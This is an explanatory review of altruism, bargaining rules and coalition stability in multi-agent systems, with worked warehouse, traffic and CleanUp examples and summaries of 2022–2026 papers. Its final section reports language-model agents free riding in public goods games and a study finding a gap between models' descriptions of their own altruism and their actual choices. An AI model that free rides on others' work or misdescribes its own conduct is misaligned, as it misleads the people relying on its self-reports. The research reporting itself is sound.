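The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over their fallbacks, which are what each would get if talks failed. If the three would otherwise work alone, their fallbacks are $10, $10 and $4, and the agreement adds $12 in total. The product of three gains with a fixed sum is largest when the gains are equal, so each agent gets $4 more than its fallback.

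| Rule | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $14.67 | $14.67 | $6.67 |
| Nash bargaining solution | $14 | $14 | $8 |
| Nucleolus | $14.50 | $14.50 | $7 |

The nucleolus first satisfies, as far as possible, the group with the strongest reason to leave, then the group with the next strongest reason, and so on. All three divisions are in the core. Cara does best under Nash bargaining because the only fallback it uses is everyone working alone, so it doesn't account for how well Ann and Ben work as a pair.

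### When no division is stable

Suppose that any two of three agents can get $1 together, while one alone can get nothing. If Ann and Ben take 50 cents each, Cara can offer Ben 60 cents and keep 40. Ann can then make Cara a better offer, and so on. To be in the core, a division would have to give each pair at least $1. Adding up the three pairs counts every agent twice, so the shares would have to total at least $1.50. There is only $1 to divide, so the core is empty.

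Full altruists would not have this problem, because every division has the same total and so none of them would gain by forming a new pair. But partial altruism does not help, because an agent with a share of x dollars has an altruistic utility of x + α(1 − x), which rises with x for any α below 1. The same pairs would still break away.

The Shapley value always exists, and here it gives each agent a third of a dollar. However, it can be unstable even when the core is not empty. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, Ann and Ben each own a left glove, Cara owns a right glove, and a matching pair is worth $1. The only division in the core gives Cara the whole dollar. If Ben got anything, Ann and Cara would have less than $1 between them and could do better without him, and the same applies to Ann. The Shapley value gives Cara two-thirds of a dollar and the others a sixth each. Ann and Cara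 would then have five-sixths of a dollar between them, so they would leave Ben out unless a contract stopped them.

### What contracts provide that altruism does not

A contract whose terms are in the core gives no group a reason to refuse it, but it still needs enforcement. The client could pay Ann and Ben, who might then keep Cara's share. Some bargaining procedures reduce what an outsider has to impose. *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (2026) describes two procedures in which selfish players choose an efficient outcome in equilibrium. One yields Shapley payoffs, and the other gives each player its stand-alone payoff plus an equal share of the remaining gain. Which payoffs result depends on whether players may reject the prices that others propose. Someone must still make the players pay those prices, whereas altruists need no enforcement once they have their preferences.

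In return, a contract can guarantee each agent a minimum. If the agreed payoffs are in the core, no agent or group gets less than it could earn by itself. Altruism doesn't guarantee a minimum, and in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, partial altruism can leave a cooperator with less than it would get among selfish agents.

Payments can sometimes guarantee each party a minimum without a prior agreement on what everyone will do. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) studies parties who train a shared model, each choosing how much to contribute at its own cost. With Shapley payments, every Nash equilibrium gives each party at least what it could achieve alone, because a party can always switch to the contribution it would choose by itself. Because contributions never make anyone's results worse, its Shapley share is then at least the value of working alone.

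Contracts also change who bears a sacrifice. Suppose all four drivers start on the narrow road, where each trip takes 4 minutes. If they are full altruists and reach the even split, the two who stay have 2-minute trips, but the two who move to the wide road still take 4 minutes and gain nothing. Under Nash bargaining with payments, each driver on the narrow road would pay a driver on the wide road the equivalent of 1 minute, and all four would be 1 minute better off. If the cheaper robots in Butler and colleagues' model had separate owners, those owners could also ask for compensation for the extra danger.

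Bargaining can leave weak agents worse off than altruism would, because it rewards agents with good alternatives. If Cara could earn $6 alone instead of $4, her Nash share would rise from $8 to $9.33, even though the team would earn no more. An agent that contributes nothing gets nothing under the Shapley value or in the core, but an altruist might still help it, as the parent in the earlier example helps a poorer child.

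Attitudes to risk also affect how much each agent gets. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents divide a pie. One has a utility equal to its share, and the other is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of its share. Nash bargaining gives the risk-averse agent only a third of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum possible utility, gives it 38%. Two full altruists who maximised the sum of these utilities would give it a quarter. Doubling the scale of the risk-averse agent's utility would make the altruists give that agent the whole pie, but would not change either bargaining solution.

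### Is cooperative game theory harder to use?

Butler and colleagues prefer to adjust each robot's utility, partly because cooperative games "often lack consensus on solution concepts" and can require much more computation. They cite Deng and Papadimitriou's 1994 paper on the complexity of these solutions.

The warehouse example supports the point about consensus, since three respectable rules give Cara three different amounts. But altruism only moves this disagreement to the choice of welfare weights λ_i, which can be just as contentious as choosing between the Shapley value and the nucleolus. Agreeing on Nash equilibrium as a solution also does not settle which of several equilibria the agents should play.

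In games without any special structure, the core and the exact Shapley value take more computation than an altruistic choice. The core has a condition for every possible group, and an exact Shapley value requires the earnings of every group. Three agents can form 7 groups, but twenty can form more than a million. An altruistic agent only has to compare its own options, given what the others are doing.

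Many games, though, have structure that makes the Shapley value easier to compute. In the warehouse, Ann and Ben earn $6 more together than apart, Cara earns $2 more with either of them, and all three together earn a further $2. The Shapley value splits each bonus equally among the agents who create it, so Cara gets the $4 she earns alone plus her shares of the bonuses, or 4 + 1 + 1 + ⅔ = $6.67. If bonuses arise only between pairs, the calculation for twenty agents requires just 210 numbers, one for each agent and one for each pair. Without such structure, researchers can estimate the shares by sampling orders of arrival.

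Non-cooperative games can also be hard to solve. Garrido-Merchán notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so no known method is fast for all games. Altruists whose welfare function is a potential can find an equilibrium by taking turns to make improvements, but this may take very many steps and lead to a poor outcome. Computational difficulty is therefore a good reason to avoid exact Shapley values in a large, unstructured team, but a weak reason to prefer altruism in general. A better reason to prefer it for Butler and colleagues' robots is that a team with a single owner has no earnings to divide.

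### Shapley shares as rewards

A designer can also use Shapley shares to reward agents that act separately. Garrido-Merchán compares them with difference rewards. Cara's difference reward is $36 − $26 = $10, the amount she adds when she arrives last. Her Shapley share of $6.67 averages this with the smaller amounts she adds when she arrives earlier. The Shapley shares add up to $36, while the three difference rewards add up to $50, which is more than the client pays.

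The gap can change what agents do. Suppose joining the others costs Cara $8 in effort and raises their pay by $10, so the group gains $2 overall. Cara will join if she is a full altruist or receives her difference reward, but not if she receives a Shapley share of $6.67.

Shapley shares do lead to equilibria in this game because they have a potential, which is a number assigned to each group so that an agent's share always equals the rise in the number when the agent joins. The number is 23 for Ann and Ben and 29.67 for all three, so Cara's share is 6.67. Subtracting effort from this number gives a potential for the agents' decisions about whether to work. When Cara joins, this second potential falls from 23 to 21.67, although total pay minus effort rises from 26 to 28. The agents therefore settle on the outcome without Cara, which maximises the potential but not welfare.

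The same thing can happen when agents choose where to work. Suppose two agents can each cover site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 4. If both choose A, the Shapley value gives each of them 5. Neither will move to B for 4, so the total is 10 instead of 14. A full altruist would move, because a second agent at A adds nothing. But neither reward is always better. In the earlier example with two sites, the altruists got stuck in a worse outcome, while equal splitting, which is the Shapley share there, led to the best one.

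*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform, such as a video site, that has a fixed budget to encourage contributions but does not know what contributing costs each person. If the platform divides the budget in proportion to Shapley shares, there may be no equilibrium unless people randomise their choices, even when contributions have diminishing returns.

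They show that another rule avoids this problem. If the group S contributes and creates a value of v(S), the platform pays contributor i

B · (v(S) − v(S without i))/v(S)

This rule has an equilibrium whenever values have diminishing returns and each person's cost c_i is below the budget B. Rearranging the condition for joining shows that a person joins exactly when this raises the product of v(S) and the factors (1 − c_i/B) of all contributors. This product therefore acts as a potential, although finding an equilibrium can still be hard.

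If no one's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, the platform could buy at most 2.11 times the value in any such equilibrium, even if it knew everyone's costs. As the largest cost becomes small relative to the budget, this factor approaches 2. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a factor below 2 if it ignores private costs and does not randomise.

### Two selfish travellers

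How much the choice of bargaining solution matters in practice depends on how different the available agreements are. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) tests this with two agents crossing a map to separate destinations. At certain points, they can save time by working together, for example to open a gate, but whoever arrives first may have to wait.

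Each agent wants only to shorten its own trip. Shedlezki and Agmon prove that at least one equilibrium always exists, and that in any equilibrium with cooperation, the agents travel separately, meet, cooperate along a single stretch, and then separate for good. An algorithm finds all the equilibria worth considering in polynomial time. If there are several, the agents bargain over the probability of choosing each one. If they can't agree, they travel separately.

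The table gives results from simulations on grid maps where agents could cooperate at 70% of locations. Cooperation cut the delay at those locations to about a tenth. The table covers only cases with more than one equilibrium. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two agents' time savings, and the utilitarian solution minimises their total travel time.

| Outcome | Average total travel time above the minimum |
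|---|---|
| Utilitarian solution | 1.6% |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 3.5% |
| Egalitarian solution | 4.0% |
| Worst equilibrium | 11% |
| Separate travel | 173% |

Most of the benefit comes from cooperating at all, and the choice of bargaining solution makes little difference. Fully altruistic agents could keep to the route plan with the minimum total time, but they would save less than 2% compared with selfish agents who used the utilitarian or Nash solution. The gaps are larger on short trips, where the egalitarian solution adds 10% to the minimum total time and the utilitarian solution adds 3%. However, the simulations have only two agents, so the main difficulty of coalitions, that some agents can leave others out, cannot arise.

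### Friends in the same group

Altruism can also influence which groups form. In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who is in its own group. In *Altruistic Hedonic Games*, Nguyen, Rey and colleagues introduced a version in which agents also consider how their friends in the group feel about it. Agents may put their own preferences first and use their friends' only to break ties, weigh both equally, or put their friends' preferences first.

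*Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (Rothe and Schlotter, 2025) gives an example with five agents. Each agent values a group at 5 points for every member who is a friend, minus 1 point for each other member who isn't. B and C are friends with each other and with A and D. E's only friend is D.

| Agent | Value if all five stay together | Value if the others leave E |
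|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 |
| B and C | 14 each | 15 each |
| D | 14 | 9 |
| E | 2 | 0 |

A selfish D would stay with E. Suppose instead that each agent scores a group by its least happy member, counting only itself and its friends there. If all five stay together, D gives the group a score of 2, because of E. If A, B, C and D leave without E, D gives the new group a score of 9, because E no longer counts. A, B and C also prefer to leave, so D abandons a friend because this kind of altruism ignores anyone outside the group.

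*Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe, 2023) shows that this kind of altruism can even lead an agent to prefer an arrangement that is worse for itself and all its friends. In the first arrangement of the paper's example, agent 1 is in a pair with one friend while two other friends are alone. In the second, agent 1 is in a larger group with those two friends, and the first friend is in a different group. All four agents are better off in the second arrangement. But if agent 1 gives equal weight to itself and its friends in the same group, it prefers the pair, because the average value is 10 in the pair and about 8.7 in the larger group. The remedy is to count all friends, whichever group they are in. D would then take into account that leaving reduces E's value from 2 to 0, and would stay.

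Altruism does not make these games easy to solve. Rothe and Schlotter prove that checking whether any group wants to break away is coNP-complete when agents weigh their friends' views at least as heavily as their own. Others had already shown the same for agents who put themselves first. No known method can quickly confirm in every case that an arrangement is stable. *A Simulator for Hedonic Games* (2017) reports that a stable arrangement always exists if agents put themselves first, but lists this as an open question for the more altruistic versions.

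### Coalitions on the road

Concern limited to one's own group can also make traffic worse, as in work by Hayrapetyan and co-authors that Chen and colleagues cite. In a variation on Brown's three-road example, road 1 takes 1.5 hours, road 2 takes 2x hours when a fraction x of all drivers use it, and road 3 takes 1 hour. Half the drivers can use only roads 1 and 2, and the other half can use only roads 2 and 3. If everyone is selfish, the first half take road 2, the second half take road 3, and every trip takes an hour.

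Now suppose the first half form a coalition. Its members delay one another on road 2, so the coalition sends some of them to road 1. But as they leave, selfish outsiders move over from road 3 until road 2 takes an hour again. In equilibrium, the members are split evenly between roads 1 and 2. Their trips average 75 minutes instead of 60, while outsiders' trips still take an hour.

| First half of drivers | Second half of drivers | Average trip, all drivers |
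|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 60 minutes |
| Care only about each other | Selfish | 67.5 minutes |
| Care about everyone | Selfish | 75 minutes |
| Care about everyone | Care about everyone | 58 minutes |

Extending the first half's concern to all drivers makes the result worse if the second half remain selfish. The altruists then avoid road 2 completely, and the selfish drivers take all the space they leave. A binding agreement could prevent this by requiring the selfish drivers to stay on road 3. This would not lengthen their trips, which take an hour on either road.

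## Altruistic rewards in learning agents

The drivers and robots in earlier examples could work out how their choices would affect others. Agents trained by reinforcement learning start without that knowledge. They try actions, receive rewards, and gradually shift towards whatever has earned more. A designer can make them altruistic by changing the reward. If agent i earns r_i from the task at some moment, it trains on

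r_i + α · (the other agents' rewards at that moment)

Altruistic rewards apply altruistic utility at every time step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the sum of these rewards over an episode.

### A dirty river and a shared orchard

Many of the experiments use two simulated worlds. In CleanUp, agents move around a grid with an orchard and a river, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Cleaning the river earns no reward and takes an agent away from the orchard, so CleanUp is a public goods game spread over space and time.

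Harvest has apples but no river. An apple grows back faster if there are other apples nearby, and never grows back if there are none. Agents that quickly pick every apple do well for a while and then have nothing to eat, as in the tragedy of the commons.

Edward Hughes and co-authors checked in 2018 that CleanUp is a dilemma for learning agents. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), they trained some agents that could not clean and gave the rest a small group reward. In groups of five, agents did better when everyone cleaned than when nobody did, but an agent that never cleaned did best of all if the other four cleaned.

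A high total in Harvest is weaker evidence of cooperation, because in some versions agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents learned to keep the orchard alive by using the beam to shut out competitors, rather than by picking less.

Researchers first tried several kinds of social preference in these worlds and in simpler games. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer gave agents a weighted sum of their own and others' rewards, and proved that this makes a good equilibrium more likely in Stag Hunts. Hughes and co-authors used inequity aversion. Kevin McKee and co-authors used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person prefers to divide rewards, and studied groups whose members differed in it.

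*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combined altruism with a preference for equality. In both CleanUp and Harvest, its agents collected more in total, and shared it more equally, than selfish or inequity-averse agents. Altruism mainly encouraged agents to contribute, while the preference for equality encouraged them to do so mutually.

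### Why a shared reward is hard to learn from

An agent learns less about the effects of its own actions from a reward that depends on others, as in the earlier example of 100 agents learning whether to work or rest. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Altruism does not make everything harder to learn, though. Suppose seven agents' apple counts vary independently and by similar amounts from episode to episode. Picking an extra apple gives the picker a reward of 1. An agent that cleans loses 1 apple but then produces half an apple for each of the seven agents. The variance of an agent's altruistic reward is (1 + 6α²) times that of its own apple count, and cleaning changes this reward by 3α − 0.5. The number of trials needed to notice a gain is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gain. The table shows the number of trials relative to the number a selfish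 agent needs to learn that picking apples increases its reward.

| Altruism weight | Trials to learn that picking pays | Trials to learn that cleaning pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – (cleaning does not pay) |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.1 |

More altruism makes the benefit of cleaning easier to detect and the benefit of picking harder to detect. Agents need to learn both, so in this example they learn fastest with an intermediate weight. In the real task, a clean river raises all the counts at once, which adds to the noise. Difference rewards would remove much of that noise.

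### Seven altruists who collected too few apples

Xu and colleagues' experiment in CleanUp suggests that this problem can be severe. They trained seven agents, each with its own neural networks and a view of only part of the map. Training ran for 300,000 steps, in episodes of 100 steps. All the agents were fully altruistic (α = 1), but one group trained on the sum of the agents' rewards and another on the product.

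| | Trained on the sum | Trained on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Apples per episode, end of training | About 40 | About 120 |
| Who collected them | Two agents | All seven, in similar amounts |
| Gini index | Near 0.8 | 0.2 or less |

The Gini index measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone collects the same amount and would be 0.86 here if one agent collected everything.

The agents trained on the product collected 120 apples in total, while the agents trained on the sum collected only 40, even though the sum-trained agents were trained to maximise that total. Their failure therefore did not come from having the wrong goal. Xu and colleagues attribute it to credit assignment, because each agent was rewarded for other agents' apples whatever it did itself, and the group became stuck in fixed roles, with two agents harvesting while the others cleaned or did nothing. The group may also have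 reached a bad equilibrium that no agent could improve alone, and the results do not distinguish between these two explanations.

Training on the product, like using logarithms of payoffs, makes an apple count for more when it goes to an agent that expects to collect few. A group in which some agents collect hardly any apples therefore has a strong incentive to try different behaviour.

Xu and colleagues also varied α while training on the product. Agents with α = 0.7 collected the most apples. Full altruists collected the fewest and shared them least equally, although their Gini index was still low. The harvest also dropped at α = 0.2, which the researchers attribute to agents being less willing to clean. With another, less stable learning algorithm, the best α was 0.5.

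These numbers come from a single task, and the researchers kept episodes short so that agents that started near the orchard had an advantage. Apples also grew back fast enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply. There is no proof that the training converges to an equilibrium, and putting the product into the main algorithm breaks the argument that normally guarantees steady improvement.

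Other experiments found full altruism more productive, but often just as unequal. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) trained four agents in CleanUp. With a collective reward, one agent monopolised the apples and another mostly cleaned. Agents trained with methods that relied heavily on individual rewards, including inequity aversion, failed to learn the task.

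### The selfishness level as a training setting

In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) train each agent on its own reward plus *a* times the total reward of all agents, as in Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level. They also begin to extend the measure to games that unfold over time. In a game with two agents, they look for critical states, in which the agents face a social dilemma about how to continue. They calculate a selfishness level for each critical state and use the highest as the level of the whole game. If three critical states have levels of 0.5, 1 and 20, the game has a level of 20, even if the agents rarely reach the state with that level.

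The selfishness levels of CleanUp and Harvest were too complex to calculate, so Roesch and colleagues chose the value of a by hand. Setting a = 100, which is equivalent to α = 0.99, noticeably raised total reward in both tasks, averaged over five runs. The result is therefore better evidence about near-full altruism than about the selfishness level.

Their result seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that full altruism did worst. One difference is that Roesch and colleagues' agents shared a single neural network, so each agent's experience also trained the others. This probably makes credit assignment easier. It also makes the agents copies of one another, so the result may not apply to agents that different owners have trained separately.

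### Adjusting the learning step

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, change how agents learn from their rewards. Training adjusts the numbers inside each agent's neural network to reduce a loss, which is the negative of its reward. Let ξ record how each agent's own loss responds to changes in its own network, and let ξ_c record how the total loss responds. Selfish agents take small steps in the direction −ξ, and full altruists in the direction −ξ_c. Under Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, agents step against

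ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_c ξ_c)

Here λ sets the size of the adjustment and is not a welfare weight. H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how the slope of the loss changes.

The term with H_c helps agents leave bad resting points if λ has the right sign. Suppose the total loss is ½hx², where x is a single number, and ignore ξ. Then ξ_c is hx and H_c ξ_c is h²x. If h is positive, the loss is lowest at 0, and a positive λ makes each step towards 0 longer. If h is negative, the loss is highest at 0, and a positive λ would slow the agents' escape, so λ should be negative. The method chooses the sign during training. Li and colleagues prove that the right sign pulls the agents towards stable resting points of the total loss and away from unstable ones. The proof covers only the area near such points, so it does not guarantee the best overall outcome.

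The method was tested in a two-agent public goods game, where the total payoff is 3 if both agents contribute everything and 2 if neither contributes.

| Training method | Average total payoff |
|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.32 |
| Own payoff plus a share of the total | 2.68 |
| Full altruism | 2.81 |
| Altruistic Gradient Adjustment | 2.90 |

Each of the 50 runs lasted at most 100 steps. The selfish agents' total was still well above their equilibrium of 2, so the comparison reflects both how fast the agents learn and how good their final result is. Each step of the new method took 2.7 times as long as a step of the selfish method, but the new method needed about a third as many steps.

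With five agents in CleanUp, the method achieved a total reward of 105, about 56% more than the next best method, which added a share of the total to each agent's reward. It also did best in Harvest. In a battle from the video game StarCraft II, each of ten units earned reward for the damage it did and lost reward if it was eliminated. The units won 93% of battles against the built-in opponent, again the best result.

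In CleanUp and Harvest, Li and colleagues added a term for equality to the total loss that their method reduces. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, because some of the gain may come from fairness, as it did for Xu and colleagues. The results for these two tasks also come from only three training runs. The method needs the gradient of all the agents' combined loss, so it suits agents that one organisation trains together, although they can act separately afterwards.

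### Letting agents learn how much to share

In the methods described so far, a designer chooses the altruism weight. Ian Gemp and co-authors introduced D3C, a method in which agents learn during training how to mix their rewards or losses to reduce the price of anarchy. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues ask whether the same approach can serve goals other than total welfare.

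D3C normally requires each agent to divide up its own loss without changing the total, which limits what the group can achieve. In one of Kwon and colleagues' examples, two agents choose contributions x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1. Agent 1's loss is x_1² + (1 − x_2)², and agent 2's is x_2² + (1 − x_1)². Selfish agents contribute nothing, but the total loss is lowest when both contribute ½.

Suppose agent 1 passes a share p of its loss to agent 2, and agent 2 passes a share q of its loss to agent 1. Their best choices are then

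x_1 = q/(1 − p + q) and x_2 = p/(1 − q + p)

Each of these is above ½ exactly when p + q is above 1. Both agents can therefore contribute more than half, or both can contribute less, but no choice of shares leads one to contribute 0.2 and the other 0.8.

The same limit affects altruism weights. Relative to its own loss, agent 1 gives agent 2's loss a weight of q/(1 − p), and agent 2 gives agent 1's loss a weight of p/(1 − q). These weights are either both above 1, both below 1, or both equal to 1. The agents therefore cannot have weights such as 2 and ½, which they would need if one counted twice as much as the other in the welfare function. Kwon and colleagues prove that every pair of contributions becomes reachable if agents may also destroy some of their loss. Destroying loss is harmless when losses are only numbers in a program, but it would be harder to arrange with real costs.

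Like altruism weights, mixing also does nothing if all the agents already have the same goal.

In CleanUp, Kwon and colleagues trained seven agents with D3C to maximise total reward minus a penalty for inequality. These agents collected about as much as full altruists but shared the apples far more equally. The full altruists had settled into an efficient but unequal routine in which two or three agents always cleaned. Agents trained with D3C to maximise total reward alone harvested poorly. In a simulated road network, aiming for short and equal trips also produced shorter average trips than aiming for short trips alone. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the inequality penalty helps D3C find a good solution.

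They then put the trained agents into groups with unfamiliar partners, including free riders, reciprocators and agents that took turns cleaning. The agents trained for both welfare and equality earned the highest average reward. They did better than agents trained specifically for these groups, though the researchers cannot rule out that those agents needed more training. The researchers suspect that the advantage came from taking turns. The CleanUp results come from three runs.

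### Telling what an agent wants from how much it cares

To help others, an agent needs to know what they want, but often it can only watch what they do. Suppose a cook keeps passing onions to a colleague who makes soup. The cook may enjoy preparing ingredients or may want the colleague to succeed, and watching this pair may never show which is true. But if the cook stops passing onions when paired with a new colleague who does not care about soup, the cook probably wanted the first colleague to succeed.

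Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent in a group of n has its own intrinsic reward and gives weight λ to the average reward of the others, so λ/(n − 1) corresponds to α. The theorem covers agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. If there are n + 1 such agents, and each one appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, an observer can work out every agent's altruism exactly, and its intrinsic rewards except for a constant that does not affect behaviour. Three groups can be enough for every agent to appear twice.

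The theorem assumes unlimited observations. For limited data, Villin and Dimitrakakis propose a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of possible explanations and updates their probabilities. The method first estimates which policies probably produced the recorded behaviour, then looks for combinations of rewards and altruism that would make those policies nearly optimal.

The table shows errors in estimating altruism in randomly generated three-player games. Random guessing would produce an error of 1, and every method had the same number of recordings.

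| Method | Groups observed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| New method | Four | 0.02 |
| New method | One | 0.35 |
| Earlier method (MAMQL) | One | 0.86 |
| Earlier method (MAAIRL) | One | 3.31 |

Varied groups were not always essential, since another of Villin and Dimitrakakis's methods had an error of only 0.06 with one group. That method assumes that agents make mistakes in a specific pattern, which the simulated agents did but real people might not.

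The researchers also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom work each shift. They used the estimated rewards to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. With their method, a more altruistic partner reliably made the other chef better off. Raising the partner's altruism under MAMQL did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the altruism weight multiplied an inaccurate estimate of the chef's payoff.

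The method relies on agents knowing each other's rewards and being equally altruistic towards everyone. It has also handled only fairly small simulated worlds; the kitchen has 3,420 possible situations.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models can play these games without further training, and researchers can instruct them to be altruistic or selfish. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites GovSim, a 2024 test in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. It also notes that describing a game differently can change the models' behaviour even if the incentives stay the same. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, become free riders in public goods games.

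Instructions to be altruistic have mixed results. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated groups that live off a shared resource. In a version with simple rule-based agents, altruists lasted longer when the resource grew slowly, because selfish agents used it up. When it grew quickly, groups that were half altruistic and half selfish did best. In a version with language models, smaller models often survived longer when told to be selfish. When told to be altruistic, they sometimes took so little that they starved. These agents were right to consider others, but they misjudged what the group needed and left food that nobody ate.

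A model's description of its own altruism is also a poor guide to its behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) asked 24 models how altruistic they were, then forced them to choose between benefiting themselves and benefiting others. It found a marked gap between their descriptions and their choices.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) put groups of five frontier models into versions of CleanUp and Harvest, and none of the models fully resolved either dilemma. One agent reasoned, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The models saw only their own apple rewards, so they tended to credit a good result to their own harvesting, overlook the cleaning that had made it possible, and keep free riding in later rounds. This is also a credit assignment problem, but here the missing information is about others' contributions.

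Training can also build in concern for others. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a conversation as a game between a user and a language model. It defines the user's welfare, U, by the answer's quality and how quickly it can be read. The model's welfare, L, is a score the designers chose, based on quality, length and whether the model follows a set format for reasoning about payoffs. The length component stands for the cost of running the model. The training reward is the geometric mean of the two welfare scores, √(UL).

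Zhu and colleagues report that this reward produced the highest social welfare on all four of their main tasks. They measured social welfare with the reward's own formula, which favours the model trained on it. A fairer test is to compare the models on U + L, which another model was trained to maximise.

| Task | U + L, trained on the sum | U + L, trained on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 1.03 |
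| Writing | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| Ambiguous questions | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 1.42 | 1.45 |

The model trained on the product did better even on the sum, as Xu and colleagues' agents did in CleanUp. The differences here are much smaller, no more than about 4% except in mathematics.

Three people also rated answers from 1 to 5 for satisfaction. The model trained on the product averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate good answers. These raters did not compare it with a model trained for the user alone. On Zhu and colleagues' measure of user welfare, the model trained for the user alone scored slightly higher in writing and clearly higher on ambiguous questions and harmful or harmless requests. The model trained on the product scored higher in mathematics.
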